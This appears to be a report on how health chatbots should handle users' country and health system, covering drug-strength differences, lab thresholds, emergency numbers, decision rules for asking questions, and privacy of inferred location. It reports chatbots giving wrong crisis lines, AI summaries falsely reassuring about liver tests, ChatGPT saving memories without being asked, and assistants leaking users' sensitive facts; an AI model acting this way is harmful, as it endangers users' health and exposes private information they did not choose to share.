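| Canadian infant drops | 80 mg per 1 mL | 400 mg |

The British strengths come from the NHS's *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)*. The American strength comes from the FDA's *Over-the-Counter Pediatric Oral Liquid Drug Products Containing Acetaminophen* (2015), which recommends a single strength for children under 12. SafeMedicationUse.ca's *Imported Acetaminophen for Children* (2022) gives both Canadian strengths.

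The difference in strength between the UK and American infant liquids is fairly small. The NHS dose for a child aged two or three is 7.5 mL of infant liquid, which contains 180 mg of paracetamol. The same volume of the American liquid contains 240 mg, a third more. One such dose is unlikely to harm a healthy child, but a parent who repeated it several times a day could go over the daily limit. The error could be larger with the UK "six plus" liquid, since an American visitor who gave 5 mL of it instead of 5 mL of the liquid from home would give 56% more paracetamol.

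Canadian infant drops are a much greater danger. The British dose for a one-year-old is 5 mL, which contains 120 mg. A parent in Canada who followed that advice with infant drops would give 400 mg, more than three times as much. Four doses in a day would total 1,600 mg instead of 480 mg.

The United States once sold similarly concentrated drops alongside the weaker children's liquid. In 2011, the FDA found that confusion between the two strengths had made infants seriously ill, and that some had died of liver failure. Many manufacturers then switched their infant products to the weaker strength, as the FDA's *Questions and Answers* explains. Both products were sold in the same country, but a chatbot that gave the volume for another country's product could cause the same kind of overdose.

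The opposite error usually does less harm. A child given 1 mL of British infant liquid instead of 1 mL of Canadian drops would get 24 mg rather than 80 mg, and the pain or fever would probably continue.

Even a chatbot that guesses the country correctly may assume the wrong concentration for a medicine. During a shortage in 2022, Canada allowed imports of foreign children's medicines, and the Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Considerations for imported children’s acetaminophen* (2022) warned pharmacists about differences in concentration. A chatbot that gives a dose by volume should therefore also give it in milligrams and state the concentration it has assumed, so that a parent can check it against the label.

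### Misapplied thresholds

Most threshold errors cause harm slowly. A Canadian may worry and make an unnecessary appointment if a chatbot wrongly calls an HbA1c of 5.8% prediabetes. An American who is told that the same result is normal may miss early advice on preventing diabetes. Neither is in immediate danger, and a doctor or later test may correct the mistake. Until then, the user is unlikely to notice it unless the laboratory report shows a different range.

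False reassurance can do more harm when the disease is more serious. In January 2026, Google removed its AI-written summaries for two searches about normal liver test results after a Guardian investigation. Gizmodo reported that the summaries gave many numbers without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. The diabetes charity DRWF repeated the investigation's warning that people with serious liver disease could think they were healthy.

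According to Talk Android, a weak source for this claim, the numbers came from the website of Max Healthcare, an Indian hospital company. If so, Google presented one provider's ranges to readers elsewhere as if they were universal. But the summaries also ignored sex and age, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from location. These reports don't describe any injuries.

### Services that are missing or unaffordable

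A wrong emergency number can delay urgent help, though the user will usually notice when the call fails, and many can find the right number. Some chatbots gave a journalist in London the numbers of American crisis lines. This is more serious than an ordinary mistake because someone in a suicidal crisis may not try again after a failed call.

Routine advice can also send a user to a service that doesn't exist or has a different number where they are. The NHS recommends contacting its 111 service if a child has had too much paracetamol. A parent in Toronto who dialled 111 would not reach a nurse, because Ontario's advice line is 811.

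Harm from cost is harder to notice in advance. For a resident of England, going to A&E "to be safe" takes time but little money. An uninsured American who follows the same advice may get a large bill, or may stay at home to avoid one. Advice to check insurance first, which is meant for Americans, can also cause delays for patients elsewhere who have free public care. The triage experiment in six languages can't show how often such harm occurs, because its patient was fictional.

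### Why some users face more of the risk

Conversational cues most often suggest the wrong health system for migrants, travellers and people caring for relatives abroad. A chatbot can have high overall accuracy and still infer the wrong system for many of them.

Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 users have cues that match their health system, and the chatbot guesses the system correctly for 98% of them but for only 60% of the other 500. It would make 190 errors in the first group and 200 in the second. Its overall accuracy would be 96.1%, but more than half the errors would affect the 5% of users whose cues don't match their health system. These numbers are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones.

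The same people may also find it harder to notice errors. The man who moved from Brazil to Manchester may not know what a British doctor would normally advise, and he may still use a meter and medicines from Brazil. Travellers may need to replace a medicine in a country where its name refers to a different one. The woman in Toronto who looks after her father in São Paulo can't see his tablets or the label on the bottle.

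Foreign medicines can also reach people who never travel. RAPS reported that the FDA had warned a company for supplying American employees with foreign-branded drugs through their workplace health plans. The FDA worried that employees would trust the plan and not question the drugs.

### A ranking by severity

A rule for when to ask users about their health system should depend on how bad each error would be. This ranking orders errors by their worst plausible result, assuming the user acts on the wrong answer. It is a judgement based on a few cases, most of them from outside AI.

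| Rank | Error | Worst plausible result | Would the user notice? | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong emergency or crisis number | Death within minutes or hours | Usually at once, but after losing time | Chatbots that gave American crisis lines in London; no known injury |
| 2 | Wrong drug, or several times the right dose | Death or organ failure within hours or days | Often only after symptoms start | Dilacor; infant deaths from confused paracetamol strengths |
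| 3 | Glucose read in the wrong unit | Unconsciousness or death within hours, or harm from prolonged high glucose | Sometimes, if the reply names the unit | The 2005 meters, with mostly temporary effects |
| 4 | Missing or unaffordable route to non-emergency care | Delayed treatment or a large bill | Often only on arrival or when the bill comes | None among the cases here |
| 5 | Wrong threshold for a slowly developing condition | A missed chance of prevention, or unnecessary worry and tests | Perhaps at the next appointment | The liver summaries, with no known injury |

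The details of a message can change the order. A glucose of 30 without a unit belongs at the top because it is an emergency in either unit, and a small difference in paracetamol strength near the bottom.

Severity is also only one part of the expected harm:

expected harm = chance of a wrong guess × chance that the user acts on it before anyone notices × severity

Naming the assumed unit, drug strength or country reduces the second factor, even when the chatbot's guess is no more accurate than before.

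## Deciding whether to infer, ask or answer for several systems

Suppose the person with the 5.8% result adds, "The only thing I take is paracetamol for headaches." The word "paracetamol" makes it unlikely that they are in the United States or Canada. To decide whether the chatbot can answer without asking, a designer has to know how unlikely that is and how much a mistake would matter.

### How cues combine

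Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. A health system's probability before the cue is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. To get the posterior, multiply the prior by the chance that a user in that system would produce the cue. Do this for every system, then divide each product by the total so that the results add up to 100%. In symbols, for a system s and a cue c:

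P(s | c) = P(c | s) × P(s) ÷ Σ P(c | t) × P(t)

P(c | s) is the chance of the cue among users in system s, and the sum covers every possible system t.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The third column is the chance that a user who names this painkiller calls it "paracetamol", and the fifth is the chance that a user who reports an HbA1c result gives it as a percentage.

| Health system | Prior | Chance of "paracetamol" | After "paracetamol" | Chance of HbA1c in % | After both cues |
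|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.40 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.99 | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 0.10 | 0.97 | 22% | 0.15 | 5% |
| Canada | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1% | 0.98 | 1% |
| Australia | 0.04 | 0.90 | 8% | 0.60 | 7% |
| India | 0.20 | 0.80 | 36% | 0.98 | 51% |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.70 | 31% | 0.70 | 32% |

For the United Kingdom, the product is 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.097. The six products add up to 0.448, so the United Kingdom's share is 0.097 ÷ 0.448, or about 22%.

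The word "paracetamol" lowers the probability of the United States from 40% to 3%, but it doesn't identify Britain. Nearly everyone in Britain uses the word, but so do most people in India, and this imaginary chatbot has twice as many Indian users as British ones. The percentage is then strong evidence against Britain, which drops to 5%, while India rises to 51%. A chatbot that took "paracetamol" as a sign of a British user would have picked a country about a tenth as likely as India.

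A designer should add together the probabilities of the systems that lead to the same answer, because the user didn't ask which country they live in. Many Indian doctors use the American range, under which 5.8% is prediabetes. If this user's doctor does, India and the United States together give that answer a probability of 55%. Britain and Canada, where the result is below the range, account for only 6%. The other 39% belongs to Australia and the countries grouped as "other", whose ranges the designer would have to look up.

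### Cues that repeat each other

The calculation multiplied the two cues' chances as if they were independent within each country. Often they aren't. The correct chance for the second cue is its chance among users in that system who have already produced the first:

P(c₁ and c₂ | s) = P(c₁ | s) × P(c₂ | c₁, s)

Suppose the user had written "paracetamol" and "anaemia", with no percentage. Perhaps only 2% of all patients in the United States write "anaemia", but perhaps 60% of those who write "paracetamol" do, because most of them learned their English elsewhere. Suppose also that 90% of patients outside the United States write "anaemia".

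Using 2% would cut the probability of American care from 2.7% to 0.06%, while using 60% would cut it only to 1.8%. The 2% calculation double-counts the fact that the user learned British-style English, which makes the chatbot most overconfident about migrants.

A cautious designer can group cues by source, such as the user's schooling, the laboratory or the insurer, and count only the strongest cue in each group. This loses some information, but it's much safer than multiplying all the cues together.

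### Where the numbers come from

The prior should describe the people who use the product, not the world's population or the model's training text. If the same message reached a chatbot on a British pharmacy's website, the prior might be 95% for the United Kingdom and 1% for each of the other five groups. After updating on "paracetamol" and the percentage, the probability of the United Kingdom would still be 88%, compared with 5% in the first example.

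The probability of each cue is harder to estimate. A company could count how often each cue appears among users who have stated where they get their care, but these users may write differently from those who haven't.

Researchers who build assistants that ask questions often have the language model estimate the probabilities. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) had a model propose a few possible meanings of a request and score how well each fitted the conversation. They did this partly because trustworthy priors and cue probabilities may not be available. They also note that a model's internal probabilities can shift with typos or text length. For health systems, real counts would be better where designers can get them.

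### When a guess is good enough

Let p be the probability of the leading answer, L the loss if the chatbot gives that answer and it is wrong, and a the cost of asking. Guessing has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Asking costs a, assuming that the user replies and the chatbot then answers correctly. The chatbot should therefore infer only when:

(1 − p)L < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a ÷ L

Setting a to 1 lets us measure L in questions. If a wrong dose is as bad as 20 unnecessary questions, L is 20 and p must be above 0.95 for the chatbot to guess. If a mistake is only 1.5 times as bad as a question, a p of just over one third is enough, so the chatbot should guess even when it is more likely to be wrong than right.

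At a probability of 55%, the answer "yes, that's prediabetes" passes the test if L is 1.5 but fails if L is 3, which requires a probability above two thirds. Designers should work with clinicians to set L for an HbA1c label, because it depends on a judgement about worry and missed prevention.

If some wrong answers are worse than others, (1 − p)L becomes a sum over the other systems of each one's probability times its loss, which is zero for any system where the answer is the same.

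The rule also changes when some users don't reply. If a share r of users answer the question and the rest act on the chatbot's best guess, asking prevents only r(1 − p)L of the loss. If half of users reply and L is 20, the chatbot should infer once p passes 0.90 instead of 0.95.

This rule is a simple application of what decision theorists call the value of information, or how much better a decision is likely to be once someone has the answer to a question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant asks only if that value outweighs the burden of asking. For each candidate question, it considers the possible replies, works out the best action after each, and compares the average result with that of acting now.

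Dong and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, in which the assistant keeps asking until its confidence passes a fixed threshold. In one test with mixed stakes, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases correctly earned 10. With 0.01 points deducted per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best-tuned threshold scored 11.49. Across four kinds of task and several sizes of deduction, their method equalled or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Although the researchers chose the points, so the scores don't measure how much a wrong diagnosis matters to a patient, the results show why one confidence threshold poorly suits a chatbot that discusses both prediabetes labels and children's doses.

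A designer also can't assume that more reasoning will help a model make this choice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, on ambiguous questions. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very little clarification, and its answers didn't improve consistently. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

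### Five ways to answer

The rule so far compares only guessing and asking, but a chatbot has at least five options. The replies below are examples, and the first two assume that the chatbot's best guess is the United States.

| Response | Possible reply to the HbA1c question |
|---|---|
| Silent inference | "Yes, 5.8% is in the prediabetes range." |
| Stated assumption | "If you get your care in the United States, yes. Some countries start the range higher, so tell me if you're somewhere else." |
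| Clarifying question | "Which country do you get your care in? The cut-off for prediabetes differs." |
| Multi-system answer | "In the United States, yes, because the range starts at 5.7%. In Canada and Britain it starts at 6.0%, so you'd be just below it." |
| Partial answer plus question | "It's below the range for diabetes. Whether it counts as prediabetes depends on the country. Where do you get your care?" |

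Inferring the health system without saying so is best when the user has practically named it. Someone who writes "my Medicaid plan covered the test" doesn't need a reminder that the answer is for the United States. When the answer varies between plausible systems, not naming the country it assumes saves only a few words and makes a mistake much harder to notice.

A stated assumption works best when a mistake is cheap and the user can easily correct it. Some of those who get the wrong country will miss the statement, and the others will lose a little time correcting it. If s is the share who miss it and k the cost of a correction, the expected loss is:

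(1 − p) × (sL + (1 − s)k)

With another set of invented values, p = 0.55, L = 3, s = 0.3 and k = 1, stating the assumption has an expected loss of 0.72, compared with 1 for asking and 1.35 for inferring silently. If L were 20, the expected loss from stating the assumption would be about 3, and asking would be much better.

The experiments by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues support the low-stakes half of this. In one version of their question-answering test, the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, while in the other, a simulated user could reject a wrong answer and explain what they had meant. When corrections were possible, their method asked fewer questions, and even the combined number of questions and corrections was lower. By the method's estimate, asking first often had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction.

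But their simulated users knew what they had meant, so they could recognise an answer to the wrong question. A patient with an HbA1c of 5.8% usually doesn't know which range their doctor follows, so "yes, that's prediabetes" sounds equally convincing in Chicago and Toronto. The patient does know where they get their care, so if the answer names the country it assumes, they can correct a wrong guess. They can't do that if the system infers the country silently.

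A multi-system answer is best when there are only two or three different answers and each is short. Experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people also list the possible answers when there are few. The researchers gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, half of them cocktails and half soft drinks. When the customer was equally likely to want either kind, participants tended to list all the drinks if there were four and ask what the customer wanted if there were eight.

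The HbA1c question resembles the short menu because the four bodies in the first table give only two different answers at 5.8%. A question about which doctor to see, what it costs and which drugs are available could need a paragraph for every country. Even a short list can leave out the user's system. The example in the table has no entry for India, so a user there may wrongly pick Britain as the nearest match. Models also tend to add the American answer where it isn't needed, so a designer should restrict the list to systems that are plausible given the cues.

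Asking a clarifying question without giving any answer is best when a mistake would be serious, there are too many possible answers to list, and the chatbot can't say anything useful until the user replies. This combination is less common than it sounds, because most medical questions have some part with the same answer everywhere, which the chatbot can give straight away.

The fifth option does that, and it suits questions where the user needs something now but the next step depends on the health system. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, tried a version of it at Google. Their "Wayfinding AI" asked questions in one column and showed its best answer so far in another, so users could get some help before they had finished answering. In a randomised, blinded study, 130 people in the United States used both it and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash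 for their own health questions. They preferred Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, relevance, tailoring and efficiency.

This is encouraging, but the two chatbots differed in training and apparently in layout, so the questions alone may not explain the preference. The questions were also mostly about symptoms and history rather than where people got their care. Users can see why a chatbot asks how long a headache has lasted, but a question about their country may seem irrelevant unless the chatbot explains it.

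When a user asks only "is 5.8% prediabetes?", the multi-system answer is probably the best of the five. It takes two sentences, and the user can use it without first answering a question. If the user then asks what to do next, the chatbot can ask where they get their care.

### The case against asking

Every question the AI asks delays its answer, and some users leave before they get it. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, with 25,000 user messages. They drew this collection, HealthChat-11K, from two large public datasets and kept only conversations that were mainly in English. Users sent only one message in 55% of the conversations and two in another 18%.

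That 55% means a chatbot's first reply is often its only one. If that reply contains only a question, anyone who leaves gets no help. The figure doesn't measure how many people would ignore a clarifying question, though. Most of these users presumably got an answer and had no reason to write again, and many would have replied to a question.

HealthChat-11K has no figure for how often users leave out their country. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of missing context but do not measure how common it is. In one, a user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that their doctor considered the cause genetic. The categories for background information include past illnesses, family history, current medicines and "other relevant context", such as recent travel, but none is specifically for the country or health system.

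The other results suggest that users volunteer little. Messages averaged 24 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), which leaves little room for cues. Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of interaction, including giving background. Some of the conversations are years old, and people may write longer messages to today's chatbots. Researchers could still measure the missing figure by marking which of these conversations need an answer that depends on the health system, and in which of those the user states a country.

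The third drawback of asking is tedium. Asking users their country once is a small interruption, but asking in every conversation is annoying, especially to the majority whose country the chatbot would have guessed correctly.

Sayres and colleagues found in interviews that people valued questions even when an answer took several turns. In their first study, one prototype had instructions to ask between 4 and 10 questions before answering. But the ten participants had agreed to an hour-long session, and we don't know how many would have stayed for ten questions at home.

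People's habits don't settle how often a chatbot should ask, either. In a second experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following a request, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. Ratings on a 0-to-100 scale were about 20 points higher when there was more than one option, such as several cabinets, but did not rise further as the number of options grew. Making the consequences of a mistake worse added only about 4 points. A medical chatbot should give the stakes more weight than these participants did.

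### Emergencies

In an emergency, a wrong answer does more harm, and so does waiting for the user's reply. The chatbot should therefore give the advice that holds anywhere first, and never make that advice depend on the user's reply.

If a user with crushing chest pain seems to be in Japan, a reply could begin: "Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself. In Japan the number is 119. If you're somewhere else, call the local emergency number." Someone in Osaka gets the right number at once, while someone who is actually in Toronto still learns what to do and can see that the number isn't for them. If the cues don't point clearly to one country, the chatbot should first say "Call your local emergency number now" and can then ask where the person is.

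When a user reports a glucose of 30 without a unit, the AI should likewise first advise them to get urgent medical help, then ask about the unit and symptoms in the same message.

During an emergency, a chatbot shouldn't ask where someone normally gets care. A Canadian in Tokyo would correctly answer "Canada", and the chatbot could then tell them to call 911 instead of 119, Japan's ambulance number.

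### How to word the question

When asking is worthwhile, the chatbot should ask one question, about where the user gets their care, and give the reason. For the HbA1c message, it could be:

"Which country do you get your medical care in? The cut-off for prediabetes isn't the same everywhere, and 5.8% falls between the different limits."

Giving the reason for the question shows the user what their answer would change. It also helps someone who doesn't want to name a country, because they can look up the cut-off themselves or ask for both versions.

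The wording of the question matters because people answer literally. Wong suggests that a triage system ask, "Where are you currently located?" That works for giving an ambulance number or finding a clinic tonight. But the Canadian with the test result would answer "Tokyo", and the chatbot would apply the wrong range. "Where are you from?" is worse, because the man who moved to Manchester might reply "Brazil".

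If the user is writing about someone else, the AI should ask about that person. It should ask the woman in Toronto, "Which country does your father get his care in?"

Knowing the user's country is usually enough. If the user is in the United Kingdom, the chatbot should ask which part only when the answer depends on it, as it does for a fasting glucose result of 5.9 mmol/L.

A short list of choices can make the question quicker to answer. Dong and colleagues limited their assistant to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, mainly so it could calculate the value of each possible reply. A list of countries should always include "somewhere else", or users whose country is missing will pick the closest wrong option.

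Sometimes another question is more useful than asking which country the user is in. If a parent wants to know how many millilitres of paracetamol to give, asking "What strength is on the label?" directly addresses the risk of a wrong dose, while learning that the parent is in Canada would still leave two possible strengths.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, make the same point about pictures. If someone asks for an image of a family at breakfast, the kind of wood in the table hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue. They trained an assistant to ask for the missing details that matter most, and tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. Users got images closer to the ones they were trying to match than they did with the untrained version, with fewer questions and in less time. Health questions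 may differ, but the result suggests that choosing questions well can reduce the burden on users as well as improve the answer.

Once the user replies, the chatbot should use the answer for the rest of the conversation. It should ask again only if something conflicts with that answer, such as a new message about a relative abroad.

### Location that the assistant already has

Before adding a question, a designer should check what information the product already has, since some assistants receive the user's location even when it never appears in the conversation.

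OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may estimate a user's general location, such as the country, state or city, from their IP address. Sharing the device's location is optional and off by default. If memory is on, saved details such as a home city can also influence searches. That page covers web search, but OpenAI's *Privacy policy* states more broadly that the company determines a device's general area partly to give more accurate responses.

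Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists three sources for a user's general area: the device, the IP address, and the home or work address in their Google account. Google says it uses location partly to make answers more relevant.

DuckDuckGo passes less to the models behind its Duck.ai service. They get the date, the user's time zone and a preferred unit system, which the company bases on a region guessed from the IP address. City-level location is optional and off by default. The time zone doesn't settle the HbA1c question, because Toronto and New York share one. If the unit system means metric or imperial, it doesn't settle the laboratory unit either, since Japan is metric but its laboratories use mg/dL for glucose.

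Each of these sources can be wrong. OpenAI warns that a VPN or the user's network can distort the estimated location. A saved memory or home address may predate a move, and even an accurate device location shows only where the phone is.

The location is therefore another cue that the chatbot can combine with the rest. For the user who wrote "paracetamol" and gave a percentage, the earlier cues left a 5% probability that the user was in the British system. If 97% of patients in that system and 0.5% of all other patients connect from Britain, and the other cues don't change those rates, a British internet address raises the probability to about 91%. That is enough to answer the HbA1c question with a stated assumption, but less than the 95% that the rule required when L was 20.

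A company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model shouldn't assume that the model receives the user's location. If the company supplies one, the instructions should say what kind of location it is, such as "connected from Japan", "home address in Canada" or "told us she gets her care in Canada". A single field marked "country: Japan" could lead the model to use it for both the ambulance number and the HbA1c range.

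## Privacy when a model infers where a user is treated

Suppose the person with the 5.8% result writes, "My Medicaid plan paid for the test." The chatbot can tell from the mention of Medicaid which range to use, but Medicaid also suggests a low income, which the user may not have meant to reveal.

A user who writes "I live in Chicago" has chosen to share that fact. If a chatbot instead infers from "acetaminophen" and a glucose result in mg/dL that a user is treated in the United States, it creates a claim that the user never made. The user usually doesn't know about the claim, so they can't correct or object to it.

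### Why the cues are sensitive

Few people would mind a chatbot knowing that they get their care in Canada, which is true of some 40 million others. But many other cues, like Medicaid, reveal more than the health system:

- A foreign drug name can suggest migration. Dipirona, for example, is a common painkiller in Brazil that British pharmacies don't sell. A user in Manchester who asks about it has probably lived abroad, which matters a great deal to someone with an uncertain immigration status.
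- The name of a clinic can narrow a user's location to one town. If it's a fertility or HIV clinic, it also suggests why they went.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, measured how often people name a place of care in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, which 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. A language model, Llama 3.3, sorted the conversations by main health privacy risk. About 21% contained personal health information. In 8.57% of those, or roughly 3,250 conversations, the main risk was the name of a hospital, clinic or doctor. On the study's five-point risk scale, these names scored 4 and ordinary symptoms scored 3.

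The true share is probably higher. Each conversation went into only one category, so one that named a clinic and mentioned HIV could count only under stigmatised conditions. Software had also replaced many names and places with placeholders before the model processed the text. Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions and accepted 94%, but most errors were in choosing between a symptom and a named clinic as the main risk.

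### How well models infer location from text

Privacy researchers call this kind of guess an attribute inference attack when someone makes it against the user's interests. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) explains that the attacker needs only an ordinary language model and a suitable prompt. *Position* (2025) credits Staab and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023, with showing that models could infer location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation.

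*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a text whose writer complains about traffic near "the Industrial Area roundabout" and about paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. No country appears in the text, but these details together point to Qatar.

The best recent measurement of how well a model infers country comes from the same 1,057 donors. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 to name each person's country of residence from the rest. Its weighted F1 was 0.86. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a country's users that the model identifies with the share of its guesses of that country that are correct. Always guessing the most common country would score 0.26.

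The model correctly identified 95% of the Indian users, 81% of the Brazilians and 75% of the Nigerians, but only 53% of the Pakistanis. In one run, 113 of the 124 answers that named a country outside these four were the United States or the United Kingdom. In its explanations, the model often treated fluent English or technical skill as a sign of a Western user. If a chatbot mistakes a Pakistani user for an American, it may give them the wrong medical range and, if it stores its guess, create a false record about them.

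The filter didn't target place names, so the score of 0.86 doesn't show that models can identify the country from text that mentions no places. Zaman and Garimella describe using separate name-detection software, but only to count disclosures. Portuguese also helped the models by making the Brazilians easy to recognise.

The histories were also long: the typical donor had sent 427 messages. For at least half of the donors, the model settled on the right country from the first 5% of the history, the smallest portion tested, or about 20 messages for the typical donor. The result is therefore more relevant to a chatbot with a long memory than to one that receives a single HbA1c question.

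A single conversation can reveal much about a user's health but very little about their location. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) created 240 artificial conversations about mental health. One model played a user with a profile from an American health survey, and another played the chatbot. A model that saw only the conversation then tried to infer 21 facts in the user's profile. On average, it got 33% of them right on the first guess and 41% within three guesses. It correctly inferred at least one of six sensitive mental health facts in 239 of the 240 conversations.

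But the model inferred the region where the user lived in just one. Real people may reveal more, because the simulated users were told to treat personal information as private. When Wang and colleagues ran the same model on real counselling transcripts, it found evidence of the region in 12.3% of them. They couldn't check those guesses because the transcripts came without user profiles.

Income was also hard to infer. The model guessed a user's income relative to the poverty line in only 8 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 3. A user who mentions Medicaid therefore reveals information about their income that a model could seldom infer from a conversation.

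### Using, storing and passing on a guess

A chatbot that guesses where a user is treated can use the guess for one answer, store it for later conversations or pass it to someone else. The risk grows with each step, because the user finds it harder to notice the guess and undo its effects.

People seem to care about this difference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what software could infer from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences. Their average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 with the AI company using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on the user's behalf. The sample was small, fairly young and familiar with AI. Each recipient was paired with a different purpose, so the ratings can't show whether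 people objected to who received the inference or to how it was used.

A stored guess can become outdated. If a chatbot saves "user is in Japan" while the Canadian is on her trip to Tokyo, it may apply the wrong HbA1c range long after she gets home. A saved entry can also omit the uncertainty of the original guess, so a 55% chance that someone gets care in India may be stored as "user lives in India".

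Zaman and Hoque also examined 7,051 entries that ChatGPT had saved in its memory about 766 of the donors. They searched the preceding messages for commands such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found none for 95.36% of the entries. Some users may have left the memory feature on deliberately, so this doesn't show that they objected. OpenAI told users on its help pages that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered, but also that ChatGPT could save details without being asked.

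The study's model classified 2,899 of the entries, or 41%, as containing health information, and 187 of those mainly as naming a place or provider of care. The 41% is doubtful because the same model gave 5,760 entries its lowest risk score, which was meant for text with no personal health information, leaving only 1,291 with a higher score. OpenAI has since changed the feature, and by September 2026 the default was a memory summary that doesn't show users the individual entries.

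Passing on a guess is the hardest act to undo, and an assistant can do it without stating the guess. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that answer messages for a user, such as a request to arrange a hotel or a company dinner. The assistant's memory contained records that pointed to one sensitive fact about the user's health, religion or finances. A second model read only the assistant's reply and tried to guess that fact. The researchers combined 10 user profiles, 10 sensitive facts and 10 tasks into 950 cases, leaving out implausible combinations. They measured leaks only where the task didn't require the sensitive information.

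Even with an instruction not to overshare, the assistants left clues:

| Model | Reply stated the fact | Second model guessed it within three tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

In one example, the assistant asked a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which suggested diabetes. Replies that mentioned a tight budget suggested a low income.

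The figures in the last column already exclude correct guesses that the second model would have made without the sensitive records. However, Huang and colleagues generated five replies per case and counted a leak if any reply revealed the fact, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. More reasoning didn't reliably help GPT-6.1-Sol. With the same instruction, its leak rate was 29.4% at low effort and 28.6% at high effort.

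*InferPriv* didn't test location or health systems, but similar leaks seem likely. Suppose an assistant tells a new employer that its user can start "after her Medicaid renewal appointment on Tuesday". This suggests that she has a low income, when "from Wednesday" would have been enough. But if the assistant is asking a dentist whether the practice accepts Medicaid, the task requires the disclosure.

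### What European data protection law says

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. Article 9(1), quoted in a commentary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists health, racial or ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation among them. A company may process such data only if an exception in Article 9(2) applies, such as the person's explicit consent. It also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, as Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains.

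The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9's categories of sensitive data to include facts that someone could deduce. A 2022 case concerned publishing the name of a person's partner online, which can reveal the person's sexual orientation. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the Court applied Article 9 to any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information. A later case, Lindenapotheke, concerned an online pharmacy. According to Brooks, a lawyer writing for the firm Fieldfisher, the Court held that data which can indirectly reveal someone's health count as health data, even if the company didn't intend to process health data.

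A message about an HbA1c of 5.8% is therefore health data before the chatbot infers anything. Whether the inference adds another special category depends on what it reveals:

- Country of care, taken alone, is ordinary personal data.
- The name of an HIV clinic can reveal a health condition, so it probably counts as health data.
- A foreign drug name may suggest ethnic origin, but many people who use one belong to no particular ethnic group. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Court's broad reading makes it unclear where the limit lies.
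- Low income isn't on the Article 9 list, so the most sensitive thing that Medicaid suggests gets only ordinary protection. Most Medicaid patients also live outside the EU and use American services, to which the GDPR usually doesn't apply.

Zaman and Garimella repeat an argument by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt that the GDPR protects the data people provide but offers almost no protection against what companies infer. The Court's rulings weaken that argument for health data. The criticism is still fair in practice, because people can't ask a company to correct a guess they don't know about.

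The GDPR's general principles also cover ordinary personal data. Article 5 requires companies to limit data to what they need, keep it accurate and delete it when they no longer need it. Storing a guess about a user's country could break all three requirements. The rulings don't settle how these principles apply to a guess that a chatbot makes during one reply and then discards, so a company needs current legal advice on its own product.

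### Is asking more private than inferring?

Asking seems more private because the user can decline. Silent inference doesn't give them that chance.

The counterargument is that asking collects more certain information than inferring does. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a chatbot that saw "paracetamol" and a percentage assigned only a 51% probability to the user getting care in India. A direct question would have produced a nearly certain answer, and anyone who later obtained the conversation could find it with a simple search.

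This is a good reason not to ask unnecessarily, but a less certain guess isn't always more comfortable for the user. Monteiro and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong and 15 that they considered right. They were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, giving an average comfort rating of 1.74 across 23 of these, compared with 3.17 across 12 that felt intrusive but unsurprising. With so few inferences, the gap is only a rough estimate. Still, someone who has just told a chatbot their country won't be surprised that it has that information.

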